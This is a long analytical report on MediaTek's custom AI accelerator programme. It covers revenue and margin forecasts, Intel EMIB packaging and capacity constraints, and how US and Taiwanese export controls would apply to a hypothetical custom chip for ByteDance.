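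By that measure, the US brokerage's timetable for ByteDance is tight. Revenue in early 2029 would come a full year after tape-out only if tape-out happened near the start of 2028.

It isn't clear whether the second accelerator has been delayed. The earlier date was for the start of mass production and the later one for high-volume production. A chip usually takes a few months to get from one to the other, so both dates could belong to the same plan. Liu reports that Tsai and David Ku addressed rumours of a delay on the October call. The next public evidence will be whether the design tapes out by the end of December.

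### Forecasts of $2.5 billion and $16 billion

MediaTek raised its revenue forecasts several times in the year before the first accelerator shipped.

| Forecast made | Revenue in 2026 | Revenue in 2027 | Size of the 2027 market | MediaTek's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion | Several billion | Not given | Not given |
| February 2026 | More than $1 billion | Not given | Not given | Not given |
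| April 2026 | About $2 billion, in the fourth quarter | Several billion | $70–80 billion | 10–15% |
| July 2026 | More than $2 billion | Not given directly | $80 billion | 15–20% |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About $16 billion | Not restated | About 20% |

The February figure comes from *MediaTek charts data center ASIC expansion even as smartphone sales slow* (Liu), and the October figures come from *MediaTek's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026).

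The October forecast for 2026 was an increase of about 25%, from about $2 billion for the year to $2.5 billion for one quarter. The increase would be fivefold if the $2 billion were spread evenly over the year, but MediaTek had said in April that it would come in the fourth quarter.

The 2027 forecast follows from MediaTek's estimate of the market for custom AI accelerators:

10% × $70 billion = $7 billion (bottom of the April range)

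15% × $80 billion = $12 billion (top of the April range and bottom of the July range)

20% × $80 billion = $16 billion (top of the July range)

MediaTek's October figure was at the top of the range it had given in July and did not assume a larger market. Peddie's December article still uses the April share of 10–15%, so it arrives at $8–12 billion a year. The percentages are less certain than the dollar figures because they depend on MediaTek's own estimate of the market's size, and Tsai called his April estimate "first order". If the market were $100 billion, the same $16 billion would be a 16% share.

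Analysts reached a similar number before MediaTek did. In August, the consensus forecast reported by S&P Global (2026) was NT$535 billion for 2027, or $16.9 billion at MediaTek's current exchange rate of NT$31.7 to the dollar. The 2028 forecast was NT$1.4 trillion ($44 billion), which would require the second accelerator to arrive on time and sell in very large volumes.

MediaTek began shipments in September and has not yet earned most of the forecast $2.5 billion. Its total revenue in October was NT$55.0 billion, 0.7% less than in September, according to 三立新聞網's *蔡力行喊多買自家股票！ 聯發科晶片爆發投顧目標價喊破這價* (2026). It needs to average NT$77.5 billion in November and December, 41% above October, to reach the bottom of its fourth-quarter forecast, NT$210.1 billion. This is possible if Google takes most of its chips late in the quarter, and the analysts in that article kept their target of NT$220 billion.

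### Margins and the cash in inventory

The accelerator seems to be more profitable than a pure resale business would be. MediaTek expects a gross margin of 45% in the fourth quarter, give or take 1.5 points, compared with 46.3% in the third. Blackwood calculates that the accelerator will supply about NT$79 billion, or 37%, of revenue at the midpoint of the forecast. If the rest of the company keeps its third-quarter margin, the accelerator's own gross margin is:

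(45% × NT$216 billion − 46.3% × NT$137 billion) ÷ NT$79 billion ≈ 43%

The range in MediaTek's forecast implies a margin of about 39% to 47% on Google's chip. This estimate depends on the margins for phone and television chips, but a company that bought expensive memory and passed it on near cost could hardly reach 43%. So Google probably buys the high-bandwidth memory itself, or MediaTek leaves it out of reported revenue. That fits the US brokerage's view that MediaTek would earn more revenue per chip from ByteDance than from Google. It also means MediaTek's margin on Google's chip is a poor guide to its margin on a ByteDance chip that includes memory.

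Forecasts by the brokerage KGI (2026), published in July, show gross margin falling slowly while operating margin recovers:

| Year | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | NT$596 billion | 47.5% | 17.4% |
| 2026 | NT$678 billion | 46.1% | 16.0% |
| 2027 | NT$1,111 billion | 45.1% | 16.7% |
| 2028 | NT$2,363 billion | 44.0% | 17.9% |

Operating margin can rise because salaries and research costs grow more slowly than sales. MediaTek is more optimistic than KGI was. It expects an operating margin above 20% in 2027, according to Quartr's *MediaTek Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), a machine-written digest of the October call.

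The project also ties up a lot of cash. Blackwood reports that MediaTek's inventory reached NT$153.5 billion ($4.8 billion) at the end of September, up 56% in three months and 2.7 times the level a year earlier. Operations used NT$4.3 billion in cash during the quarter, after bringing in NT$24.3 billion in the previous one. MediaTek did not explain the inventory increase in its prepared remarks, but Blackwood thinks the company was probably preparing for fourth-quarter shipments.

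The figures support that explanation. Inventory rose by about $1.7 billion. At a gross margin of 43%, $2.5 billion worth of accelerators would cost about $1.4 billion to make. Sales of $16 billion in 2027 would average $4 billion a quarter, and holding one quarter's supply in advance would cost about $2.3 billion. A second large customer would increase that cost, especially if it expected MediaTek to buy the memory for its chips.

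### The second accelerator and Intel's EMIB

Tsai told analysts in April that the second accelerator would be bigger, much more powerful and more expensive than the first. TelecomLead reports that MediaTek expects it to have several times the first chip's performance per watt. MediaTek is also taking its largest technical risk on this chip, because its next-generation programme, it told the Goldman Sachs conference, would use only EMIB-T, a version of Intel's packaging method. Liu (2026) reports in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* that Google's TPU was also confirmed to be adopting EMIB.

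In the original form of CoWoS, the shared wiring layer, called an interposer, is a single sheet of silicon. It carries data quickly, but it has to be nearly as big as everything on top of it. Large rectangular interposers waste space on a round wafer, and TSMC has limited equipment for making and assembling them. EMIB's bridges need far less silicon and are set into the package's substrate, which carries the rest of the wiring more cheaply.

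EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges. These make it easier for customers to move a design over from another packaging method, according to 快科技's *双轨并行！联发科首度确认ASIC项目采用英特尔EMIB-T封装* (2026). Intel expects EMIB packages to reach eight to ten times the reticle size this year. The reticle size, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, is about 858 square millimetres, so such a package could hold roughly 6,900 to 8,600 square millimetres of silicon. Wccftech notes that CoWoS still has higher bandwidth, which matters most for high-end GPUs.

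Packaging yield matters because a fault at this stage can waste working dies and memory. If a package has *n* bridges and each connection succeeds with probability *p*, the yield, or share of good packages, is *p*^*n*, assuming the faults are independent. With ten bridges, the yield is 98% if each connection has a 99.8% chance of success, and 90% if each has a 99% chance. If the parts cost $5,000, the manufacturing cost used in the earlier illustration, each working unit costs $5,102 at 98% yield and $5,556 at 90%. Over a million chips, the difference is about $450 million.

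MediaTek said on its July call that EMIB yields had already reached a very good level, according to Liu (2026), in *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp*. MediaTek gave no figure. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, quoted by Wccftech, wrote that Intel had set a benchmark of 98%, but this is not an achieved yield. Test packages can also have better yields than a new, larger product in its first months of production.

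三立新聞網 reports that in November MediaTek hired Navid Shahriari, a retired Intel executive vice president with long experience in advanced packaging. The hire gives MediaTek more expertise for dealing with Intel and suggests that it still sees packaging as a problem to work on.

### Why another customer may have to wait

CoWoS capacity was already tight when MediaTek's first accelerator entered production. EMIB gives MediaTek a second source of packaging, but it doesn't remove the shortages of high-bandwidth memory and substrates.

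Wafer supply is a separate constraint. In April, a Bank of America analyst suggested that weak phone sales had let MediaTek move some of its 2026 wafer supply to data-center chips, and asked what MediaTek would do if it received only 80% of the wafers it wanted in 2027. Ku declined to disclose the company's policy. How MediaTek allocates a shortfall could hurt smaller customers. If Google's chips accounted for 70 of every 100 wafers MediaTek ordered and TSMC delivered only 80, filling Google's order first would leave 10 wafers for everyone else instead of 30.

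MediaTek has strong reasons to put Google first. At $16 billion, the 2027 accelerator programme would equal about three-quarters of MediaTek's current annual revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, has also bought some of MediaTek's bonds, although neither Reuters nor Blackwood mentions a guarantee of capacity in return. MediaTek said in April that it had secured capacity for 2027, and in October that it was seeking more to meet demand for the first accelerator. It has not announced any capacity for ByteDance.

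By 2028 MediaTek will also have to supply the second accelerator and chips for the unnamed second customer. ByteDance's chip would be in tape-out and testing then, so it would need MediaTek's engineers when they were busiest. By early 2029 it would also need a large share of wafers, packaging and memory. New factories may have eased the shortages by then. If they haven't, ByteDance could improve its position by paying in advance, which it can afford.

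### Nvidia's $3.5 billion

Nvidia is helping to pay for MediaTek's expansion, even though custom chips compete with its GPUs. It announced a deeper partnership with MediaTek on 31 August 2026, and Taiwanese media reported its $3.5 billion investment the next day. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* (2026) explains that Nvidia bought convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. The whole offering was a record $3.9 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering* (2026), so Nvidia bought about 90% of it and Alphabet can have bought at most $400 million.

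MediaTek was worth about $200 billion at the end of October. At that price, Nvidia's $3.5 billion investment would buy less than 2% of the company, which doesn't give Nvidia control.

The stated purpose is to expand the two companies' work on data centers, personal computers and cars. For data centers, NVIDIA (2026) said MediaTek would adopt NVLink Fusion to help customers connect their custom chips to Nvidia's server racks. Customers could then focus on the computing part of the chip and rely on Nvidia and MediaTek for the connections, memory architecture and packaging, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and MediaTek deepen partnership across AI infrastructure, PCs and automotive* (2026). Nvidia presumably expects to sell networking and other rack equipment to companies that would otherwise buy nothing from it. It made a similar bet earlier in the year by buying $2 billion of shares in Marvell,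 a MediaTek competitor.

Tsai said the bonds had already improved MediaTek's ability to secure capacity for critical components. At a trade fair in September, he also promised more spending on research and the supply chain, according to 三立新聞網's *聯發科擁超過百億美金 成「現金富翁」！蔡力行親揭MediaTek「下一步」* (2026).

MediaTek's customers do not have to use Nvidia technology. MediaTek also supports UALink, a rival standard, and Google has its own system for linking TPUs. ByteDance would have good reason to avoid NVLink Fusion, which would make its chip depend on another American supplier.

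### What carries over to a ByteDance chip

A ByteDance project begun in 2027 would benefit from much of what MediaTek has learned on Google's chip, which it started while still proving itself. MediaTek's high-speed connection circuits are already in a shipping product, and it has experience ordering, testing and delivering a data-center accelerator. It also works with both TSMC and Intel on packaging.

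Google supplied expertise and software that MediaTek can't pass on to ByteDance. Google had refined the TPU's architecture over several generations and had a compiler, libraries and engineers who knew how to move large models onto a new version. It could also test each new chip on workloads it had already run on the previous one. ByteDance isn't known to have that kind of experience with an accelerator of its own. Even if MediaTek delivers working chips on time, ByteDance could still need many months to make its models run well on them.

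Google also faces no legal limit on performance, so it can ask for the largest and fastest chip that MediaTek and its suppliers can build, whereas a chip for ByteDance would have to stay below US limits. MediaTek's ability to assemble very large packages would therefore be less useful to ByteDance than to Google, though a simpler package would be easier to make. If each connection succeeds 99.8% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, the yield is 96% for a package with 20 bridges and 99% for one with five.

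## US export rules applied to a custom chip for ByteDance

MediaTek can sell ByteDance an AI accelerator without a US licence if each chip stays under certain performance limits, and the size of the order then hardly matters. US law applies to the chip even if MediaTek designs it and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the result is the same whether ByteDance installs it in Beijing or Malaysia. The outcome for this chip depends on its speed, area and memory, and on whether MediaTek or ByteDance counts as its designer. Neither company has disclosed these facts.

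### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most US export controls. Its power over foreign goods comes from the foreign direct product rule. The version for AI chips applies US law to a chip made abroad only if the chip exceeds the performance limits on BIS's control list. The chip must also be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory whose major equipment is such a product.

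MediaTek can't realistically avoid the first condition, because advanced foundries everywhere use American machines and chip designers use American software. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes exceeding the limits without US technology as extremely challenging. MediaTek's only practical option is to avoid the second condition by keeping the chip below the limits. A Taiwanese-made chip below them falls outside this rule, so MediaTek would not normally need BIS's approval.

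For chips above the limits, ByteDance's headquarters matters more than the delivery address. A seller needs a licence to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. ByteDance's parent is a Cayman Islands company run from Beijing, so a seller would need a licence to supply ByteDance in Malaysia as well as in Shanghai.

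Some companies had doubted whether this requirement still applied. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that the headquarters requirement had survived, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A second law firm's account, Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, also traces it to November 2023. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers told the South China Morning Post that it was more a clarification than a new restriction, as reported by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

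BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended any remaining doubt when it took effect on 19 November. It describes the headquarters requirement as existing law and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires a licence for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The new licence requirement mostly affects local cloud providers that rent Nvidia GPUs to ByteDance, because ByteDance already needed a licence for any controlled chip it bought itself.

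### How BIS measures a chip

AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the control list. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the two measures that the entry now uses. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Most AI chips work in several number formats, and TPP is based on the one that gives the highest result. A chip that does 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,600 in both formats. The figure covers all the processing units in one packaged chip, so a designer can't lower it by splitting the processor into several dies in the same package.

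The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area is the total area of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in nearly all processes from 16 nanometres down, and it excludes memory stacks. This measure stops companies from buying small, efficient chips that are individually slow and combining them into a powerful system.

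| TPP of one chip | Performance density | Classification | Sale to ByteDance for a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any | Outside the limits | No licence |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Outside the limits | No licence |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b | Advance notice or licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Outside the limits | No licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b | Advance notice or licence |
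| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | Licence |

These cut-offs date from October 2023. Neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor the list of changes in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) includes new cut-offs, so the October 2023 ones were almost certainly still in force in December 2026.

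BIS created the "advance notice" licence exception in 2023 and corrected it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). The seller of a 3A090.b chip notifies BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS can allow the shipment or require a licence application. The exception suits a few borderline shipments better than a business that depends on it. MediaTek would be foolish to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a design when BIS could stop the shipments by replying to a notice.

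Under these limits, doubling a chip's speed can require four times as much silicon. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density under 3.2. A chip just below 4,800 needs about 3,000 square millimetres because its density must be under 1.6. Intel's EMIB packages are big enough to hold the larger chip, but two of the smaller chips would provide the same computing power with half the silicon.

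Most designers who want to avoid a licence will therefore keep TPP just below 2,400, as Nvidia did with the H20. That chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 814 square millimetres, so its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9. A ByteDance chip that needs no licence would probably be about as fast as the H20, whatever process TSMC or Samsung uses. A newer process would cut its power use but not the die area it needs. Engineers could fill the spare area with on-chip memory, which speeds up inference without adding to TPP.

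### Two hypothetical chips

Chip A and chip B have the same area, but chip B is more than three times as fast. Neither is based on a reported specification.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 290 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| TPP | 290 × 8 = 2,320 | 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 |
| Applicable die area | 800 mm² | 800 mm² |
| Performance density | 2,320 ÷ 800 = 2.9 | 8,000 ÷ 800 = 10 |
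| Classification | Outside the limits | 3A090.a |
| Licence for ByteDance | Not needed | Needed |

Small design changes would bring chip A under export controls. If MediaTek fitted the same circuits into 400 square millimetres, the density would double to 5.8 and the chip would fall under 3A090.b. It would also fall under 3A090.b if engineers added a 4-bit mode that ran at 870 trillion operations per second, three times the 8-bit speed, because TPP would rise to 3,480 and density to 4.35. Fast 4-bit modes are attractive for inference, so leaving one out to avoid the controls would deprive ByteDance of a feature its American competitors have.

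The US brokerage's assumed price of $20,000 to $25,000 looks high for chip A unless memory makes up much of the cost. The brokerage may have been pricing something closer to chip B, or may not have considered the limits.

### One chip or the whole order?

Entry 3A090 doesn't cap the total computing power a company can buy. It describes an integrated circuit, and TPP and performance density are both properties of a single packaged chip. If one chip A needs no licence under 3A090, a million of them don't either. Bloomberg's condition, as 杨 summarises it, sounds like a cap on the total, because it says the AI computing power a Chinese company buys must not exceed a certain threshold.

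BIS does consider total computing power in other rules, which may be where the confusion started. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for controlled chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, at one data center or across several linked ones. Each Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. More than 5,000 copies of chip A would reach the same total, but BIS wouldn't count them because chip A isn't a controlled chip.

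That difference makes a licence-free chip more useful to ByteDance than it was in October. Data centers that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they may face export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use. TikTok's video feed seems to qualify, but Doubao and Seedance do not. ByteDance could keep renting restricted GPUs abroad for recommendations and run its generative models on its own slower chips.

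Chip A could still need a licence because of the total computing power of the system it goes into. Since October 2022 BIS has required a licence for many chips, including some too slow to fall under 3A090, if the seller knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large server hall. If chip A could perform 20 trillion 32-bit operations per second, 10,000 of them in that space would reach the 32-bit threshold. MediaTek could stay below it fairly easily by leaving out most of the 32-bit circuits, since inference mainly uses shorter numbers.

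### High-bandwidth memory

BIS also controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its own. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added it to entry 3A090 as paragraph c, with a separate measure:

Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

The limit in paragraph c is 2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, which works out to about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so any modern stack is far over the limit. However, paragraph c applies to memory sold on its own. Once a packager joins the stacks to a processor, BIS classifies the finished unit by its processor, as long as processing is its main function. ByteDance can therefore receive HBM inside chip A that it couldn't freely buy as separate parts.

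The export rules make turnkey supply, in which MediaTek buys the memory, more likely. If ByteDance bought the memory and had it sent to the packager, the memory maker would be selling a controlled item to a company headquartered in Beijing. It might need a licence even if the stacks never left Taiwan before packaging. Having MediaTek buy the memory would largely avoid this problem. The US brokerage expected MediaTek to do so for commercial reasons.

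Neither TPP nor performance density limits how much HBM a finished chip carries or how quickly the chip can read that memory. This matters for inference, because a chip generating text often spends more time fetching the model's parameters than multiplying them. The H20 was a good inference chip because its memory was faster than the H100's, even though its arithmetic was much slower.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips). Later that month, the Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers the limits were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for input and output, or 1,700 for both together.

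BIS set these limits by letter, and a letter binds only the company that receives it. It isn't publicly known whether MediaTek has received one. Two HBM3 stacks provide 1,638 gigabytes per second, so under the limits Intel described, chip A could carry only one stack, which would make it a poor chip for large language models. A memory limit of this kind is probably the greatest legal risk to a chip that otherwise passes, and 杨 doesn't mention it in recounting the Bloomberg story.

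### The foundry rule and MediaTek's place on the list

A foundry can't easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be. It receives a layout, often under a contract that forbids it to analyse the design, and another company may later package several dies together. BIS concluded that some customers were misstating their chips' performance to get around the limits. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to the bureau that exports of unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China had helped supply Huawei with millions of chips.

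The January 2025 rule deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. If a logic chip comes from a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything newer, the foundry and the packager must presume that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the licence requirement applies to both kinds of company. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

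| Who vouches for the chip | What it has to confirm |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip is below the 3A090.a limits |
| The foundry, if it does the packaging outside China | The finished package has few enough transistors |
| An approved packaging company | The finished package has few enough transistors |

The basic transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. Chips without HBM get a higher limit that rises in steps to 40 billion by 2029. Earlier guidance had only raised a warning for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The stricter treatment of HBM is consistent with the claim on X that tighter controls on designs with HBM stopped ByteDance's Broadcom project in 2025.

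MediaTek is on the list of approved designers, as are Broadcom and Qualcomm. TSMC and Intel are approved packagers, which covers MediaTek's two packaging methods.

The listing matters for chip A because ByteDance needs a designer whose word TSMC may accept. On a modern process, a chip can hardly be both large enough for the density test and small enough for the transistor test, unless its TPP is below 1,600. To stay under a density of 3.2, a chip with a TPP of 2,320 needs at least 725 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a 725-square-millimetre chip would have 71 billion transistors, more than twice the basic limit.

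This could also have affected SeedChip, since no approved designer appears in accounts of ByteDance's talks with Samsung. Samsung would have had to presume that the chip was controlled unless its transistor count was low. This is a plausible reason for the lack of news about SeedChip, though no report gives it.

If ByteDance writes the logic and MediaTek lays out the chip, as reported, BIS or TSMC might regard ByteDance as the designer. Companies headquartered in China can't be approved as designers, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information. MediaTek's approval would be much less useful if it did only the physical design. The companies would be wise to ask BIS for a written opinion before tape-out.

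The November 2026 rule made this question more important. For designers without approved or authorized status, it removed some ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article, describes the change as a sharp cut to the fast track through approved packagers. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The article also reports concern that Samsung's foundry business would suffer.

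Smaller Taiwanese design firms face a deadline that doesn't affect MediaTek. They could count as "authorized" designers if they gave detailed information about themselves to the foundry, which then reported it to BIS. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that these checks added to foundries' existing duties. In April 2026 BIS (2026) gave such firms until 31 December to apply for approved status. Applicants keep their authorized status for 180 days. From mid-2027 an unapproved design firm will be of little use to ByteDance, so ByteDance will have fewer partners to choose from and MediaTek will have a stronger bargaining position.

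Approved status does not license MediaTek to sell ByteDance a chip that exceeds the 3A090 limits, even if TSMC is willing to make it. MediaTek is also unlikely to make a false statement for one customer, because it could lose its approved status. Its newer phone chips could then face the same presumption as a data-center chip. The Dimensity 9400, its 2024 phone processor, has about 29 billion transistors, just below the basic limit.

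### Licences for faster chips

Chip B needs a licence, and MediaTek would probably not get one. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, with ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. Chip B's TPP is 8,000, well below the TPP ceiling.

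The other conditions suit Nvidia much better than a company making a chip for one customer. The chip must be commercially available in the United States, and an independent laboratory there must test it. The seller must check its customers. The volume it ships to China, measured in TPP, can't exceed 50% of what it ships to US customers:

50% × 0 US sales = 0 chips for ByteDance

MediaTek would need American orders for two million copies of chip B before it could sell ByteDance one million, and a chip with that many other buyers would no longer be custom. Under the policy, ByteDance therefore has a legal route to the H200 but almost none to a custom chip half as fast. BIS could still grant a licence outside the policy, but MediaTek would have to overcome a presumption of denial.

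ByteDance and Alibaba suggested edits to these conditions through Nvidia in early 2026, a congressional committee revealed in December. According to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), which cites Reuters, the Commerce Department had shared its proposed safeguards with Nvidia. The disclosure raised concern about how seriously the administration enforces its controls, and it will probably make officials more reluctant to visibly favour ByteDance.

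### Taiwan's own controls

MediaTek must also comply with Taiwanese law, which requires an export permit for goods on Taiwan's own list of strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. In June 2026, it was considering much tougher limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* (Chen, 2026). The aim was to bring Taiwan's rules closer to US rules and to make smuggling harder.

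Chen described a proposal whose final form was still open. If Taiwan copied the US limits, chip A would pass both tests and the change would add little more than paperwork. Taiwan could also set lower limits or require a permit for every AI accelerator sold to a Chinese company. Its government would then decide on each shipment, and it has its own political reasons to be strict about Chinese computing power.

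Joint design work may raise a separate problem, because Taiwan screens technology cooperation between its companies and mainland Chinese ones, partly to stop chip expertise from leaving. A finished chip is an ordinary export, but MediaTek might need approval to give ByteDance's engineers circuit designs or detailed process information. This is another reason for ByteDance to hand over its logic and receive finished chips.

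### What could change before 2029

The US brokerage expected the first revenue from volume production in early 2029, and BIS will probably change its rules before then. BIS issued major rules on AI chips in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, January 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, about one every ten months. At that pace, it would issue two or three more before early 2029. Some could loosen the controls, as the January 2026 rule did.

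Chips designed to fit just under the limits have a worse record. Nvidia introduced the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in early 2023 to comply with the first rule. BIS restricted both in October 2023 because it had concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it had already banned. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government restricted in April 2025. None of the three stayed freely exportable for much more than a year after it went on sale. MediaTek's chip could take nearly that long just to go from tape-out to volume production.

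A new rule could also leave MediaTek with unsellable stock. The November 2026 rule gave some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive, but it did not generally exempt chips designed under the old rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025, mainly for H20 stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia could look for other H20 buyers, but MediaTek could hardly sell a ByteDance chip to anyone else. Under turnkey supply, MediaTek would own the chips until delivery, so the contract would have to specify who pays if the law changes.

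Congress could also change the rules, though less predictably. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which dealt with Chinese companies' use of controlled chips over the internet. That month a House committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block individual chip sales. The SAFE CHIPS Act, introduced in the Senate in December 2025, would bar the administration for 30 months from loosening its limits. These bills were mainly about chips that BIS already controlled, so they would hinder chip B more than chip A. Any that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

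The US government could also act against ByteDance directly by putting it on the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would require suppliers to get a licence. BIS can extend that requirement to foreign-made chips of any speed, as it did for 13 Chinese developers of AI chips in October 2023. A related rule would extend the listing to companies that listed firms own by 50% or more, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delayed it until 10 January 2027. The US government cleared ByteDance to buy H200s in May 2026, so a listing seems unlikely soon. A listing would be a much greater threat than a small change in the TPP limits, because redesigning the chip would not avoid it.

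Commerce officials may not have the final say over these export rules. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A company that bases its plans on BIS's past decisions may therefore misjudge the next one.

MediaTek can prepare for a modest tightening of the rules by designing the chip so that engineers can permanently switch off some of its processing units after manufacture. If BIS lowered the TPP limit from 2,400 to 2,000, MediaTek could disable about 14% of chip A's units to bring it down to that level, and slightly more to get below it. The density would also fall, since the area would stay the same. ByteDance would still get a chip, but a slower one for the same price. A new limit on memory bandwidth would be harder to deal with, because much of an inference chip's value comes from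 its memory speed.

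## How much computing power the purchase could add, and what that means for export controls

A million chips that need no US licence would give ByteDance about as much peak computing power as 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. That is nearly twice the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and about a seventh of the largest American one. When running AI models to answer users, the chips could match several times as many H100s, because the limits in the US control list restrict a processor's arithmetic speed but not its memory.

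### From a million chips to H100-equivalents

The research group Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. *Largest AI Data Center* lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying that by eight bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. For a chip that reaches its highest TPP at 8 bits, dividing that TPP by 15,800 therefore gives the same answer as Epoch AI's method.

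The table applies this to the fastest chips that do not need a licence under the October 2023 cut-offs, using the US brokerage's assumption of a million chips a year.

| TPP of one chip | Density condition | Logic area needed | H100-equivalents per chip | A million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,600 | None | No minimum | 0.10 | 101,000 |
| Just under 2,400 | Below 3.2 | More than 750 mm² | 0.15 | 152,000 |
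| Just under 4,800 | Below 1.6 | About 3,000 mm² | 0.30 | 303,000 |

The order would therefore add roughly 100,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents a year if MediaTek designed the chip close to one of the limits. The middle figure is the most likely, because the fastest design would need so much silicon. The number of chips is at least as uncertain as their speed. If ByteDance bought only the 100,000 units it planned for SeedChip, the middle design would add 15,000 H100-equivalents.

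A faster chip would need a licence, which MediaTek would probably not get. According to Covington (2026), the more lenient review policy of January 2026 covers exports from the United States, but BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments from abroad. A chip packaged in Taiwan would normally ship from abroad.

TPP is also a theoretical peak, as BIS defines it, and no chip sustains its peak on real work. A custom chip with good software may come closer to its peak than a GPU does.

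### Compared with ByteDance, China and the largest US data centers

ByteDance doesn't disclose how many accelerators it has. The research firm Omdia estimated that it ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. If all of them were H20s, they would match about 34,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. The 10,000 or so H200s that ByteDance received in August 2026 add the equivalent of about 10,000 more, because an H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. This count leaves out its 2025 purchases, its Chinese chips and everything it rents abroad, so the true total is probably several times higher. The 100,000 H200s that Washington was willing to let some Chinese companies buy are a firmer basis for comparison. A million licence-free chips would together have one and a half times their total arithmetic speed.

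| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| A million licence-free chips | 101,000–303,000 |
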